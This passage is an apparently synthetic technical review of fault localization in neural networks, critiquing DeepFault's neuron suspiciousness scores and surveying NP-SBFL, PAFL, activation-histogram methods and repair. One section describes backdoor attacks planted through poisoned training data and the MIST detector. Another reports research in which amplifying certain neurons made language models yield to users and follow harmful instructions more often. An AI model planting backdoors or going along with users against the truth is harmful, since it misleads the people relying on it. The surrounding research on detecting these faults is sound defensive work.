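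The claim about weights would also apply to too many neurons. Raising a single random neuron made the three MNIST networks misclassify 41%, 51% and 61% of the images. If causing errors when raised showed that a neuron's weights were insufficiently trained, many neurons in networks with 95% accuracy would be insufficiently trained. Suspicious and random neurons differ only in degree, and Eniser and colleagues don't specify how many errors a neuron must cause to count as undertrained. They also didn't change any weights to see whether accuracy improved. They list repair as future work, and others have since tried it, including Sohn, Kang and Yoo in *Arachne* (2019) and Song, Sun and colleagues in *QNNRepair* (2023).

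Eniser and colleagues put the conclusion more cautiously elsewhere, attributing to the neurons only "a degree of responsibility" for the network's poor performance. They used the five runs, the matching by layer and the significance tests to address the possibility that their formulas beat random selection by accident. They acknowledged that two image collections and six networks are a narrow base, and called for experiments on other kinds of network. They defended the scores' ability to identify the right neurons by pointing to the formulas' good record in software engineering. However, that record comes from programs in which researchers knew where the bug was.

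Comparing the scores with random selection is a sensible minimum test. The result supports the claim that counts taken from a network's ordinary failures can help predict which neurons tend to cause wrong answers when their activation increases. This could be useful for generating test images, but Eniser and colleagues didn't compare DeepFault with a standard gradient-based attack under the same 10% limit, so the scores' value even for that purpose is uncertain.

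Most later papers take the stronger reading or are vague. Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021) write in *DeepLocalize* that the experiments show DeepFault to be effective at identifying suspicious neurons. This is trivially true in one sense, because a suspicious neuron is defined as one with a high score. Kanwal and colleagues cite DeepFault among the extensions that show spectrum-based reasoning can be applied beyond ordinary program elements.

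Researchers typically evaluate fault localization methods for ordinary code on programs with known faults, as Pearson and colleagues note, and they can do the same for networks. Ghanbari, Thomas and colleagues, in *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks*, tested their tool on 109 known bugs, and it ranked the buggy layer first for 53 of them. A comparable test of DeepFault would be to corrupt the incoming weights of one hidden neuron in a working network until accuracy dropped, then check where DeepFault ranked that neuron.

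## What it could mean for a neuron to be faulty

To test whether a method finds faulty neurons, researchers first have to decide what makes a neuron faulty. With code this is usually clear. A programmer who knows that a function should sort fractions can see by reading it that swapping only the numerators is a mistake. But training sets a neuron's weights, and nobody writes down what they are for or what their values should be. The only specification is for the network as a whole, and it consists of images with their correct labels.

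*DeepLocalize* notes that a wrong classification doesn't necessarily mean the network has a bug, because no network can guarantee 100% correct answers. A sorting function that gets 4% of its lists wrong has a bug, but a digit classifier with the same error rate may be doing as well as its designers expected.

Someone who calls a neuron faulty could mean any of these:

- Association: the neuron tends to be active when the network fails.
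- Cause: the neuron's activation produces the failure, so silencing the neuron, or changing its activation in some other way, corrects the answer.
- Repair: changing the neuron's weights corrects the failures and leaves the right answers right.

A faulty line of code usually meets all three definitions: failing tests run it, it produces the wrong values, and rewriting it fixes the program. It also violates a specification, which is why the programmer rewrites that line and not the others. A neuron can meet one definition without meeting the others, and a suspiciousness score measures only its association with failing tests.

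### Innocent neurons with high scores

Suppose 150 of 1,000 test images are blurred, and the network misclassifies 60 of the blurred images and 40 of the 850 sharp ones. One neuron detects blur and is active on exactly the blurred images, so AF = 60, AS = 90, NF = 40 and NS = 810. Tarantula gives it a suspiciousness score of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86. But the network fails on these images because blur has removed detail the network needs, and the neuron only detects the blur. The neuron may even help. If later layers use it to rely less on fine detail, silencing it would cause more failures. Scoring each class separately doesn't solve the problem, because any class can contain blurred images.

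In an ordinary program, a line that writes an error message has a similar record. The programmer reads it, sees that it only writes a message, and moves on to the next line. Someone with a ranked list of neurons can't read a neuron to see what it does.

Suppose two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming weights and biases, but one has outgoing weights of zero. The two have the same activation on every image, so they have the same four counts and the same score under every formula. But the neuron with zero outgoing weights can't affect the network's answer, because the next layer multiplies its activation by zero, while the other may have a large effect on the answer.

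DeepFault's image-altering experiment couldn't distinguish these neurons either. Their gradients are identical, so raising either neuron's activation means altering the image in the same way, and the network then makes the same mistakes. Such exactly matched pairs are artificial, but the scores ignore outgoing weights, so any neuron with very small outgoing weights poses a milder version of the problem.

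The disconnected neuron could still be a good place for a repair. If it is active mostly on 3s that the network mistakes for 8s, adding an outgoing weight that favours 3 would change the output mainly on those images. The neuron would then count as faulty under the repair definition, although it has never caused a failure.

### Faults that no active neuron reveals

Some people draw a bar through the middle of a 7. Suppose one neuron detects the bar, but its bias is too low, so it stays inactive when the bar is faint, and the network misreads those 7s. The neuron is active more often when the network classifies correctly than when it fails, so it gets a low suspiciousness score and ranks near the bottom. Yet it is faulty by the cause and repair definitions, because raising its activation on the misread images would correct them, and so would raising its bias.

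Wrongful inactivity is easier to trace in code than in a network. If a program wrongly skips a line, an earlier condition caused the skip, and that condition can be flagged as suspicious because it ran. But a neuron may wrongly stay inactive because of a mistake in its own bias, in which case no active neuron reveals the mistake.

The fault may also lie outside the network. If none of the people who supplied the training images cross their 7s, the network may never develop a detector for the bar. Every weight could be exactly what training should have produced from those images, and the mistake would be in the data collection. The suspiciousness formulas would still rank some neuron first, perhaps one that responds to horizontal strokes and that the network needs for other digits.

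### From association to cause

Recent experiments on language models provide a real example in which predicting errors seems to differ from causing them. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for neurons that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model answered trivia questions, then fitted a classifier to these measurements with a penalty that favors using few neurons. Fewer than one neuron in a thousand was enough to predict hallucinations. In the model Gemma-3-27B, the selected neurons distinguished false answers from true ones with 83.6% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for the same number of random neurons.

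Gao and colleagues then multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. With larger factors, the models generally accepted false premises more often, gave up correct answers more often when the user objected, and followed more harmful instructions. The researchers concluded that the neurons represent a general tendency to go along with the user, and that false answers are one result of it. If they are right, "faulty" is a poor description, since the model should usually go along with the user.

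Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on two smaller models and again found neurons that predict false answers. But silencing nine of them in Gemma 3 4B lowered the model's accuracy on trivia questions from 0.496 to 0.472. If those neurons had been causing false answers, silencing them should have raised accuracy. Silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 0.482, so more than half of the drop may have had nothing to do with which neurons they silenced. Doubling the nine neurons' activations didn't improve accuracy either, giving 0.490.

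Cavus and colleagues treat the drop as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. That is reasonable, but the effect is the opposite of what we would expect if the neurons caused errors. This may be partly because they kept every neuron with a nonzero weight in the classifier, while Gao and colleagues kept only those with positive weights. The nine may therefore include some neurons that are more active on correct answers.

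The search also did not identify a unique set of neurons. Cavus and colleagues selected 22 neurons across three sets of questions, and 19 of them had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When they refitted the classifier on resampled data, two fits shared on average only 45% to 69% of the neurons selected in either.

This kind of overlap is also a problem for the cause definition. Suppose the right class would lead the wrong one by 1.5 without two neurons that each add 2 to the wrong class's score. With both neurons active, the wrong class wins by 2.5. Silencing either one still leaves the wrong class ahead by 0.5, so neither counts as a cause when tested alone, even though silencing both corrects the failure.

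A neuron can also cause a failure without being at fault, like the closed-loop detector that helps the network recognise 8s but can make it mistake a 3 for an 8. Similarly, if a faulty line in a program sets a count to zero, a later line that divides by the count will crash the program. The crash would not happen without the division, but the specification shows that the division is correct and the count is wrong. Nobody has a specification for the parts of a network that would show whether a neuron is at fault.

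The repair definition has the opposite weakness of being too easy to satisfy. For a single image, almost any active neuron in the last hidden layer satisfies it. If the wrong class leads by 0.6 and the neuron's activation is 1.5, raising its weight to the right class by more than 0.4 reverses the result. The hard part is leaving the network's other answers unchanged. Even a repair that does this shows only that the neuron was a good place to intervene, since the repair may compensate for a fault somewhere else.

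### The same function with different scores

Two networks can give identical outputs on every possible input and still have different suspiciousness scores. The simplest case uses tanh, an activation function whose output lies between −1 and 1. It is symmetric about zero, so tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For a neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and an outgoing weight v, this means that

v × tanh(w·x + b) = (−v) × tanh(−w·x − b)

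The left side is what the neuron passes on to a neuron in the next layer. The right side is what it passes on after someone reverses the signs of its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. If the weighted sum is 0.5 and the outgoing weight v is 2, the activation is 0.46 and the contribution is 0.92. After the reversal, the activation is −0.46, the outgoing weight is −2, and the contribution is still 0.92. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this sign flip among many changes to a network's weights that leave its outputs the same.

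With a threshold of 0, however, the flip swaps the inputs that activate the neuron with those that don't. Suppose neuron A from the earlier comparison of the three formulas uses tanh.

| Version | AF | AS | NF | NS | Tarantula | Ochiai | D*, exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 300 | 20 | 600 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1600 |
| Signs flipped | 20 | 600 | 80 | 300 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 11.8 |

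The neuron goes from fairly suspicious to trustworthy, though the network computes exactly the same function. In practice, a tester gets one version or the other by chance. Training usually starts from random weights that are as likely to be negative as positive, so the two versions are equally likely at the start, and each training step then adjusts them in mirror-image ways.

A defender of the scores could reply that a line's record also depends on how someone wrote the program. A programmer can replace a conditional statement with arithmetic that gives the same results, and every test will then run that line. But her task is to correct the text she has, so it makes sense for the score to depend on it. Nobody chose the sign of a tanh neuron or has a reason to prefer one sign to the other.

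One remedy is to compute each score twice, once for activity and once for inactivity, and keep the higher value. A flip would then not change the score at a threshold of 0. This would also raise the score of the neuron that misses faint bars on 7s, but it would make every harmless neuron more likely to score high by chance.

DeepFault's own networks use leaky ReLU, which is not symmetric about zero, so the sign flip doesn't apply to them, but rescaling does. Multiplying the input of a ReLU or leaky ReLU neuron by a positive number c also multiplies its output by c. Multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the network's outputs unchanged. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023) describes both the ReLU rescaling and the tanh flip with the bias included.

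Rescaling doesn't change the score at a threshold of 0, because a positive activation stays positive. At a higher threshold, it can. The neuron from the earlier five-image example, with activations of 1.8 and 0.9 on the failures and at most 0.3 on the successes, has a Tarantula score of 1 at a threshold of 0.5. If c is 2, the activations on the failures become 3.6 and 1.8, but the highest activation on a success becomes 0.6, so the neuron is now active on one success and its score falls to 0.75. If c is 0.25, all five activations are below 0.5 and the score is undefined.

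For the rescaled neuron, a threshold of 0.5 is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 / c for the original. A single threshold above zero therefore affects neurons differently for reasons unrelated to the function the network computes. Neuron coverage similarly divides neurons into active and inactive. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) also cast doubt on neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, where they found that test suites with higher coverage tended to expose fewer defects.

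Silencing experiments avoid the problem, so the cause definition, despite its difficulties, at least concerns what the network does. Setting a neuron's activation to 0 removes its whole contribution to the next layer, and a flip or a rescaling doesn't change that contribution.

### Whether one neuron is the right unit

All three definitions assume that it makes sense to blame a single neuron. Many researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks compute internally, doubt this. One reason is that single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts (see *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example from ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. One channel (a set of neurons that share their weights)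 in its second-to-last layer responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is a pattern of activity across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns.

Such mixtures can hide a neuron's association with failure. Suppose a network often misclassifies digital clocks and never cauliflowers. A neuron that responds only to clocks might be active on 30 of 100 failures and 20 of 900 successes, for a Tarantula score of 0.93. If it also responds to 200 cauliflowers, it is active on 220 successes, and its score falls to 0.55, barely above the 0.5 of a neuron that is always active. Scoring each class separately would solve this case, but it wouldn't help with a neuron that responds to two unrelated features of the same class.

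Treating a neuron as either active or inactive makes it harder to separate the concepts it responds to. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that in a Llama language model, different concepts tend to produce different ranges of activation in the same neuron, with limited overlap. If one concept usually produces an activation near 1 and another an activation near 3, a threshold of 0 marks the neuron as active for both, and a threshold of 2 marks it as active only for the second. No single threshold isolates the first concept, which may be the one associated with failure.

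Eniser and colleagues suggest a possible answer. They prefer deeper neurons on the grounds that these learn more meaningful representations. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) provides some support for this. In a version of ResNet-50, it found relatively more neurons for textures and colours in the lower layers, and more for animals and objects in the higher ones.

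But a neuron that responds to complex objects may respond to several different ones. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) compared two stages of an image classifier and found significantly more polysemantic neurons in the later stage. The later stage's median polysemanticity score was higher than three quarters of the scores in the earlier stage. The most polysemantic neurons responded to features such as fur and stripes in the earlier stage, and to dog faces and car wheels in the later one. The channel for clocks and cauliflowers is also close to the output. Deeper neurons seem to be more abstract without being more specific, so the reply doesn't work.

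Recent work on language models provides better support for neurons. Researchers who distrust neurons often use sparse autoencoders, extra networks that re-express a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned features, ideally with one concept per feature. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations based on neurons could be as compact as those based on these features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many features learned by a related tool each track one neuron.

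Some polysemanticity may also be only apparent. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Cammarata has proposed that much of it comes from generalising across related patterns. *VisionLogic* (2025) describes a possible example, a unit in an image network that responds to both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular. If so, the unit detects a single shape, even though the two concepts look unrelated to people.

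These findings make it more reasonable to analyse networks neuron by neuron. They still give more support to analysing groups than individual neurons, because controlling even subject-verb agreement took about 100 neurons. DeepFault selects a group but scores each member separately. The evidence for neurons also comes from language models and may not apply to small image networks like those in DeepFault's experiments.

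### Faults in the training program

"Fault" keeps its ordinary meaning when it refers to the program that trains a network, because a person wrote that program and another person can read it and find the mistake. *DeepLocalize* describes a developer who asked on Stack Overflow why a network wasn't learning. The program used the wrong loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) for a classifier, and two of the network's layers had no activation function. Mistakes like these can affect every weight in the network, so ranking neurons would be of little use for finding them.

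DeepLocalize, Wardat and colleagues' tool, looks for such faults during training. It records activations, weights, gradients and the loss, and checks them for warning signs, such as infinite values, weights that stop changing or a loss that starts to rise. It then reports the layer and the phase of training in which the problem appeared. In the Stack Overflow case, it took 0.14 seconds to point to the second layer, in the phase when training adjusts the weights. It detected 34 of 40 buggy programs and located the fault in 21. The debugging aids in Keras, the software library these programs used, detected at most 32 and located none.

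Ghanbari and colleagues' tool, deepmufl, uses mutants, which are copies of the model with a small deliberate change in each. It ranks parts of the model by how changing them affects the tests that the model passed and failed. Using only some of the mutants halved the running time for a trained model, but the tool then ranked the faulty layer first for 49 bugs instead of 53.

A newer tool, DEFault, learns the warning signs from examples. Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, planted faults in 60 programs, producing 14,652 variants, about two thirds of them faulty. They trained classifiers to recognise seven kinds of fault from measurements taken during training, such as swings in the loss and memory use. If the fault seems to be in a layer, another classifier examines the program's structure, and an explanation method called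 SHAP shows which structural features led to its prediction. On 52 real faulty programs, DEFault detected faults with 94% accuracy and identified their kind with 63% accuracy, compared with 69% and 13% for DeepLocalize. When a program had several faults, identifying one of them counted as success.

General-purpose language models can also locate faults. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) compared four specialised tools with GPT-4, released in 2023, on 13 programs with planted faults and nine with real ones. GPT-4 read the code and listed likely faults. On average it found 84% of the known faults in a program, while the best specialised tool found 31%. Only 39% of the fault types GPT-4 named were correct, though no other tool did better than 23%. The real programs came from Stack Overflow, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them during training.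 That can't explain the whole result, because GPT-4 found every planted fault but only 62% of the real ones.

Both comparisons left out faults in the training data, such as a lack of crossed 7s.

Kim and colleagues also checked whether each program had only one fix. Starting from the faulty version, they changed one setting at a time, such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) or the number of neurons in a layer. They trained every candidate ten times and kept those that did at least as well as the known fix. On average they found 69 alternative fixes for each planted fault and 28 for each real one. Three digit-recognition programs, with 170 to 291 fixes each, account for most of the alternatives for planted faults, where the median is 20. When Kim and colleagues counted these alternatives as correct, GPT-4's average rose to 91% and the best specialised tool's to 61%.

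So even when researchers plant a fault themselves, there may be many equally good places to correct it. The programs in this comparison had between 9 and 27 settings each. The smallest network in DeepFault's experiments has 18,680 adjustable parameters, which probably leaves far more ways to correct a failure and far less reason to locate the fault in one neuron.

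## Spectrum scores for paths, states and activation distributions

DeepFault scores each neuron separately and ignores what the neuron passes to the next layer. Several later methods keep the spectrum but count something else. The closest to DeepFault is NP-SBFL (neural pathway spectrum-based fault localization). Hashemifar and colleagues, who reran DeepFault as a baseline for NP-SBFL, argue that a mistake in one neuron spreads along its outgoing connections, so testers should look for faulty paths through the network.

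### Neurons that contributed to the answer

NP-SBFL first works out how much each neuron contributed to the network's answer on a given image, using a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. This takes the output score of the class the network chose and divides it among the neurons of the last hidden layer, in proportion to what each passed on. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons of the layer before, and so on back to the input:

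Rⱼ = Σₖ (xⱼ wⱼₖ / Σᵢ xᵢ wᵢₖ) × Rₖ

Here xⱼ is the activation of neuron j, wⱼₖ is its weight to neuron k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance that neuron k has already received. If biases are ignored, the relevance in each layer adds up to the class's output score.

Suppose the class score is 6, and the last hidden layer has three neurons with activations of 2, 1 and 0 and weights to that class of 2.5, 1 and 4. Each neuron's relevance is its activation times its weight, so the relevances are 5, 1 and 0. If two neurons in the previous layer contributed 1.5 and 0.5 to the first neuron's sum, they receive three quarters and one quarter of its relevance of 5.

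In each layer, NP-SBFL then labels as critical the smallest set of neurons whose total relevance exceeds a chosen fraction of the output score. Hashemifar and colleagues set this fraction to 0.7. In the example, the total relevance must exceed 4.2, so the first neuron is enough.

Relevance solves two of the problems with DeepFault's counts. A neuron with zero outgoing weights has no relevance, so it is never critical. Flipping a tanh neuron's signs or rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change what it passes on, so the critical set stays the same. But a neuron that is wrongly inactive also has no relevance. The third neuron in the example has the largest weight but a relevance of zero. A detector that misses the faint bar on a 7 would also have zero relevance. Meanwhile, a loop detector that works correctly is likely to be critical on the 3s that the network mistakes for 8s, because it contributed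 to that answer.

### A problem in the counting

NP-SBFL next collects the usual four counts for the critical neurons, with an activation threshold of 0, and computes Tarantula, Ochiai or a third formula called Barinel. Barinel is AF / (AF + AS), the share of failures among the inputs that activate the neuron. The k highest-scoring neurons in each layer together form the "path". The method does not require strong connections between these neurons, and it scores each neuron separately rather than the path as a whole. Two neurons that cause failures only in combination can therefore each receive a low score.

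The counts themselves are puzzling. With ReLU, an inactive neuron has an activation of 0, so its relevance is 0 and it can't be critical. Every critical neuron is therefore active. If only critical neurons enter the counts, NF and NS are always 0, and Tarantula as Hashemifar and colleagues write it becomes

(AF / AF) / (AF / AF + AS / AS) = 0.5

for every neuron that was critical on at least one failure and one success. Ochiai becomes the square root of Barinel, so those two formulas rank neurons identically.

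The published accuracies fit this reading. Ochiai and Barinel gave identical figures in 31 of 36 NP-SBFL comparisons, while Tarantula gave different ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Ochiai and Barinel differ in another table, which records how often altered images activated the selected neurons. But if the program counts this way, Tarantula's choice of neurons depends largely on how it breaks ties. Counting whether a neuron is critical, instead of whether it is active, would avoid the problem.

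Hashemifar and colleagues see the similar results from different formulas as support for their approach. In their rerun of DeepFault, Tarantula and Barinel gave identical results throughout, but this was inevitable because both formulas rank neurons by the ratio of AF to AS when all neurons share the same totals of failures and successes.

### Activating a path layer by layer

Hashemifar and colleagues use DeepFault's test, which alters correctly classified images to make the selected neurons more active. The difficulty with a path is that an alteration that activates neurons in one layer may switch off those in another. Multi-stage gradient ascent (MGA) addresses this by working through the layers from first to last. If aₗ is the total activation of the selected neurons in layer l, the alteration at that layer aims to increase

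aₗ + Σₘ (aₘ − |aₗ − aₘ|)

where m runs from the first layer to layer l. The subtraction penalises imbalance between layers. With totals of 3 and 5 in two layers, the objective at the second layer is 5 + (3 − 2) + (5 − 0) = 11. An alteration that changed the totals to 1 and 7 would leave their sum at 8 but lower the objective to 9, and totals of 4 and 4 would raise it to 12. After each layer, MGA adds a multiple of the gradient to the image and moves on to the next. Hashemifar and colleagues also tried a single-stage version (GA), which raises all the selected neurons at once.

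They ran all three methods on the six networks from their rerun. The table gives the percentage of altered images that the network still classified correctly, with neurons selected by Tarantula.

| Network | k | DeepFault | NP-SBFL, GA | NP-SBFL, MGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_1 | 1 | 38 | 25 | 48 |
| MNIST_1 | 10 | 57 | 82 | 34 |
| MNIST_2 | 1 | 44 | 65 | 34 |
| MNIST_2 | 10 | 72 | 68 | 35 |
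| MNIST_3 | 1 | 62 | 41 | 26 |
| MNIST_3 | 10 | 80 | 74 | 31 |
| CIFAR_1 | 10 | 42 | 60 | 31 |
| CIFAR_1 | 50 | 49 | 78 | 21 |
| CIFAR_2 | 10 | 63 | 47 | 38 |
| CIFAR_2 | 50 | 57 | 52 | 34 |
| CIFAR_3 | 10 | 93 | 56 | 41 |
| CIFAR_3 | 50 | 86 | 65 | 31 |

MGA caused more errors than DeepFault in 16 of the 18 comparisons with Tarantula and in all 18 with Ochiai, counting the intermediate values of k. Unlike DeepFault, MGA didn't generally weaken as k grew.

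This large difference is weak evidence about which neurons are faulty, because most of MGA's advantage seems to come from how it alters images. GA and MGA start from the same scores, but on MNIST_1 at k = 10, GA left 82% of the images correctly classified and MGA left 34%. GA caused more errors than DeepFault in only 11 of the 18 Tarantula comparisons, even though GA's limit on pixel changes was five times as loose on MNIST.

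The methods also targeted different numbers of neurons. DeepFault selects k neurons across the whole network, while NP-SBFL selects k in every layer. With k = 10 on MNIST_3, which has eight hidden layers of 20 neurons, NP-SBFL selects 80 of the 160 hidden neurons and DeepFault selects 10.

MGA also made larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the largest change to any pixel averaged 44 to 47 brightness levels out of 255, compared with 25 for DeepFault. MGA's nominal limit there was 0.6% of the range, or 1.5 levels, so it must have applied to each step rather than to the total. On CIFAR-10, Hashemifar and colleagues measured how natural the images looked and found that DeepFault's looked more natural.

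They then applied MGA, but not DeepFault, to four more image collections. The share of images still classified correctly ranged from 20% for traffic signs to 43% for a collection of 101 kinds of object. The largest pixel change averaged 108 levels on pictures of clothing and 158 on faces. The change on faces is more than half the range, so a wrong answer on them may not be much of a failure.

As in the rerun of DeepFault, there was no random baseline, though running MGA on k random neurons per layer would have been cheap.

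### What the detection rate measures

The "fault detection rate" of 96.75% is an average over six networks and three values of k. It is apparently the share of misclassified images that activated the selected neurons, and the share among all altered images is almost the same, at 96.9%. So misclassified images were no more likely than others to activate the path, and the rate mainly shows that MGA activates the neurons it targets.

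With Barinel on MNIST_2 at k = 1, the network misclassified 67% of MGA's altered images even though, according to the published figures, none of them activated the path. Something else in the alterations must have caused those errors.

Hashemifar and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 between path activation and failed tests, and conclude that covering more critical paths strongly predicts a higher failure rate. But they seem to have correlated the two nearly equal shares above. For DeepFault with Tarantula on MNIST, correlating those shares gives almost exactly the 0.99 they report, while correlating path activation with the misclassification rates from their accuracy table gives −0.6.

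### Sequences of states in a recurrent network

NP-SBFL doesn't support recurrent networks, and DeepFault's counts don't fit them well either. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time, for example a film review word by word, and uses the same neurons at every step. Their activations, called the hidden state, change after each word and carry information to the next step. A neuron may be active after the third word and inactive after the fourth, so it isn't clear what "active on this review" should mean.

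*PAFL* (Ishimoto, Kondo and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by converting the network into a probabilistic automaton, a simplified model that moves between a limited number of states with fixed probabilities. Such conversions typically group similar hidden states and treat each group as one state. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) describes one such method, which combines clustering with an algorithm that learns the probabilities. After the conversion, a review becomes a sequence of states, such as A, B, B, C.

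PAFL scores n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive steps in such a sequence, by how strongly their presence is associated with failure. The survey *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) describes an earlier use of this idea on ordinary code, in which Nessa and colleagues ranked sequences of statements and then derived a list of suspicious statements from the top sequences.

A sequence of states can be associated with failure even when each state alone is not. Suppose a network misclassifies 20 of 620 reviews. State B occurs in 90% of both the failures (18 of 20) and the successes (540 of 600), so its Tarantula score is 0.5. State C occurs in 80% of each and also scores 0.5. But B followed directly by C occurs in 12 failures and only 60 successes, so the pair scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86. In the experiments, PAFL's scores identified faulty parts when n was greater than 1.

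To evaluate the scores, the group averaged the suspiciousness of the n-grams in each input and checked whether the network did badly on inputs with high averages. An earlier report in Japanese, *確率的オートマトンとn-gramに基づくRNNに対するバグ限局* (Ishimoto, Kondo and colleagues, 2022), compared this way of selecting inputs with random selection on two difficult collections of film reviews. In 83% of the settings, the network was less accurate on the inputs PAFL selected than on randomly selected ones. The 2023 study used eight datasets and three kinds of recurrent network, and compared PAFL with an existing fault localization method. PAFL was better at selecting inputs related to the network's mistakes in 66.74% of the settings.

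These results show that the scores help predict errors. But a flagged sequence, like the blur detector, may only mark inputs that are hard to classify, such as sarcastic reviews.

PAFL avoids blaming a single neuron, because each automaton state summarises the activations of many neurons. But an automaton state has no weights of its own, so a developer who knows that B followed by C is suspicious still doesn't know which weights to change. PAFL also replaces one arbitrary choice, the activation threshold, with another, the number of states. If there are too few, the automaton merges hidden states that the network treats differently, and if there are too many, most n-grams are rare and their Tarantula scores are unreliable.

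### Histograms of activation values

Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2024) instead use "spectrum" to mean a histogram of activation values. As Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) describe in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, the tester runs the network on a set of inputs and collects the activations of a layer. The tester then scales them to a common range and divides that range into equal intervals called bins. The spectrum is the share of values in each bin.

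For example, suppose three neurons have scaled activations of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 on one image and 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1 on another. With four bins between 0 and 1, three of the six values fall in the lowest bin and one in each of the others, so the spectrum is 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

This is a different object from the hit spectrum that Eniser and colleagues define. A hit spectrum consists of four counts for one neuron, and computing it requires a threshold and a record of which answers were wrong. The histogram describes a whole layer, has no on/off threshold and takes no account of whether the answers were right. It also doesn't yield a suspiciousness score, so testers compare the histograms of different networks instead of ranking neurons within one. (The word has yet another meaning in *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026), which treats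 the activations in a layer as a signal, like a sound recording, and measures its frequencies.)

The histogram pools neurons because they don't correspond from one network to another. If a developer trains the same network twice from different random weights, neuron 12 in the first may have the same function as neuron 40 in the second. Swapping neurons within a layer leaves the histogram unchanged, but flipping the signs of a tanh neuron can change it because positive values become negative.

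According to Pasini and colleagues' summary, Humbatova and colleagues found that networks with similar types of fault tend to have similar histograms, and that the histograms predicted the type of fault with reasonable accuracy. The histogram can therefore help diagnose the type of fault, but it discards the information needed to locate the fault in particular neurons.

### Detecting planted backdoors

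Pasini and colleagues use these histograms to detect backdoors, also called Trojans. An attacker adds altered examples to the training data so that the network gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a certain trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The network behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so an ordinary test suite contains none of the failures that a method like DeepFault needs to count.

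MIST is a tool for developers who have a trusted network and update it with new data that they can't fully check. It first measures how much a harmless update changes the histograms. It splits the trusted training data in half, trains a network on one half and continues training on the other. For each class, it then measures the distance between the histograms of the last convolutional layer's weighted sums, taken before the activation function is applied, from before and after the second stage. It repeats this with 15 different splits to get a set of distances typical of harmless updates.

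For a real update, MIST computes the same distances, one per class, as a list x and compares them with the typical ones:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ contains the average distances from the harmless updates and Σ describes how those distances vary together. With a single class, this is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. If harmless updates change the histogram by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, a change of 0.18 gives D² = (0.08 / 0.02)² = 16. MIST flags an update when D² exceeds a limit that harmless updates should exceed only once in a thousand times, assuming that their distances are normally distributed. The limit is 10.8 for one class and 29.6 for ten.

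Pasini and colleagues tested MIST with eight kinds of attack on four image collections, using ResNet-18, a standard image network. MIST detected 286 of the 320 networks with backdoors and raised no false alarms. Its average accuracy, with harmless and malicious updates weighted equally, was 95%, compared with 75% for the best of three existing detectors. It did worst on photographs of faces, missing 23 of 80 backdoors.

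Pasini and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours MIST, which uses a trusted earlier version of the network that the other detectors don't require. The lack of false alarms is also limited evidence, because MIST seems to have been tested on only 40 different harmless updates, the same ten for every attack on a given collection. When they added one more harmless round of training before the update, MIST wrongly flagged 6 of the 40, far more than one in a thousand. (The column headings in their table for this experiment seem to be out of order, but the accuracies imply this count.) They recommend recomputing the typical distances when new trusted data becomes available.

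The experiments used attacks from a standard software package with default settings. They didn't cover an attacker who knew about MIST and might try to plant a backdoor that changes the histograms less.

Even so, this is a better test than the one DeepFault passed, because the researchers planted the faults and knew which networks had them. MIST's output, however, applies to the update as a whole. The distances show which classes' histograms changed most, which might give a developer somewhere to start, but Pasini and colleagues didn't test whether those classes are related to the backdoor.

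## Repairing the network as a test of fault localization

Some researchers use fault localization to decide which weights of a trained network to change. This is a stricter test than DeepFault's, because a repair has to correct the network's original failures, while DeepFault only caused new ones. If a method has found the right weights, changing them should correct many failures and preserve nearly all the correct answers.

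### Failures corrected and successes broken

Correcting failures is easy if nothing else matters. Raising the bias of the output neuron for 3 far enough makes the network call every image a 3, which corrects every misclassified 3 and ruins the other nine digits. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure both effects:

repair rate = failures corrected / failures targeted

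break rate = successes broken / successes checked

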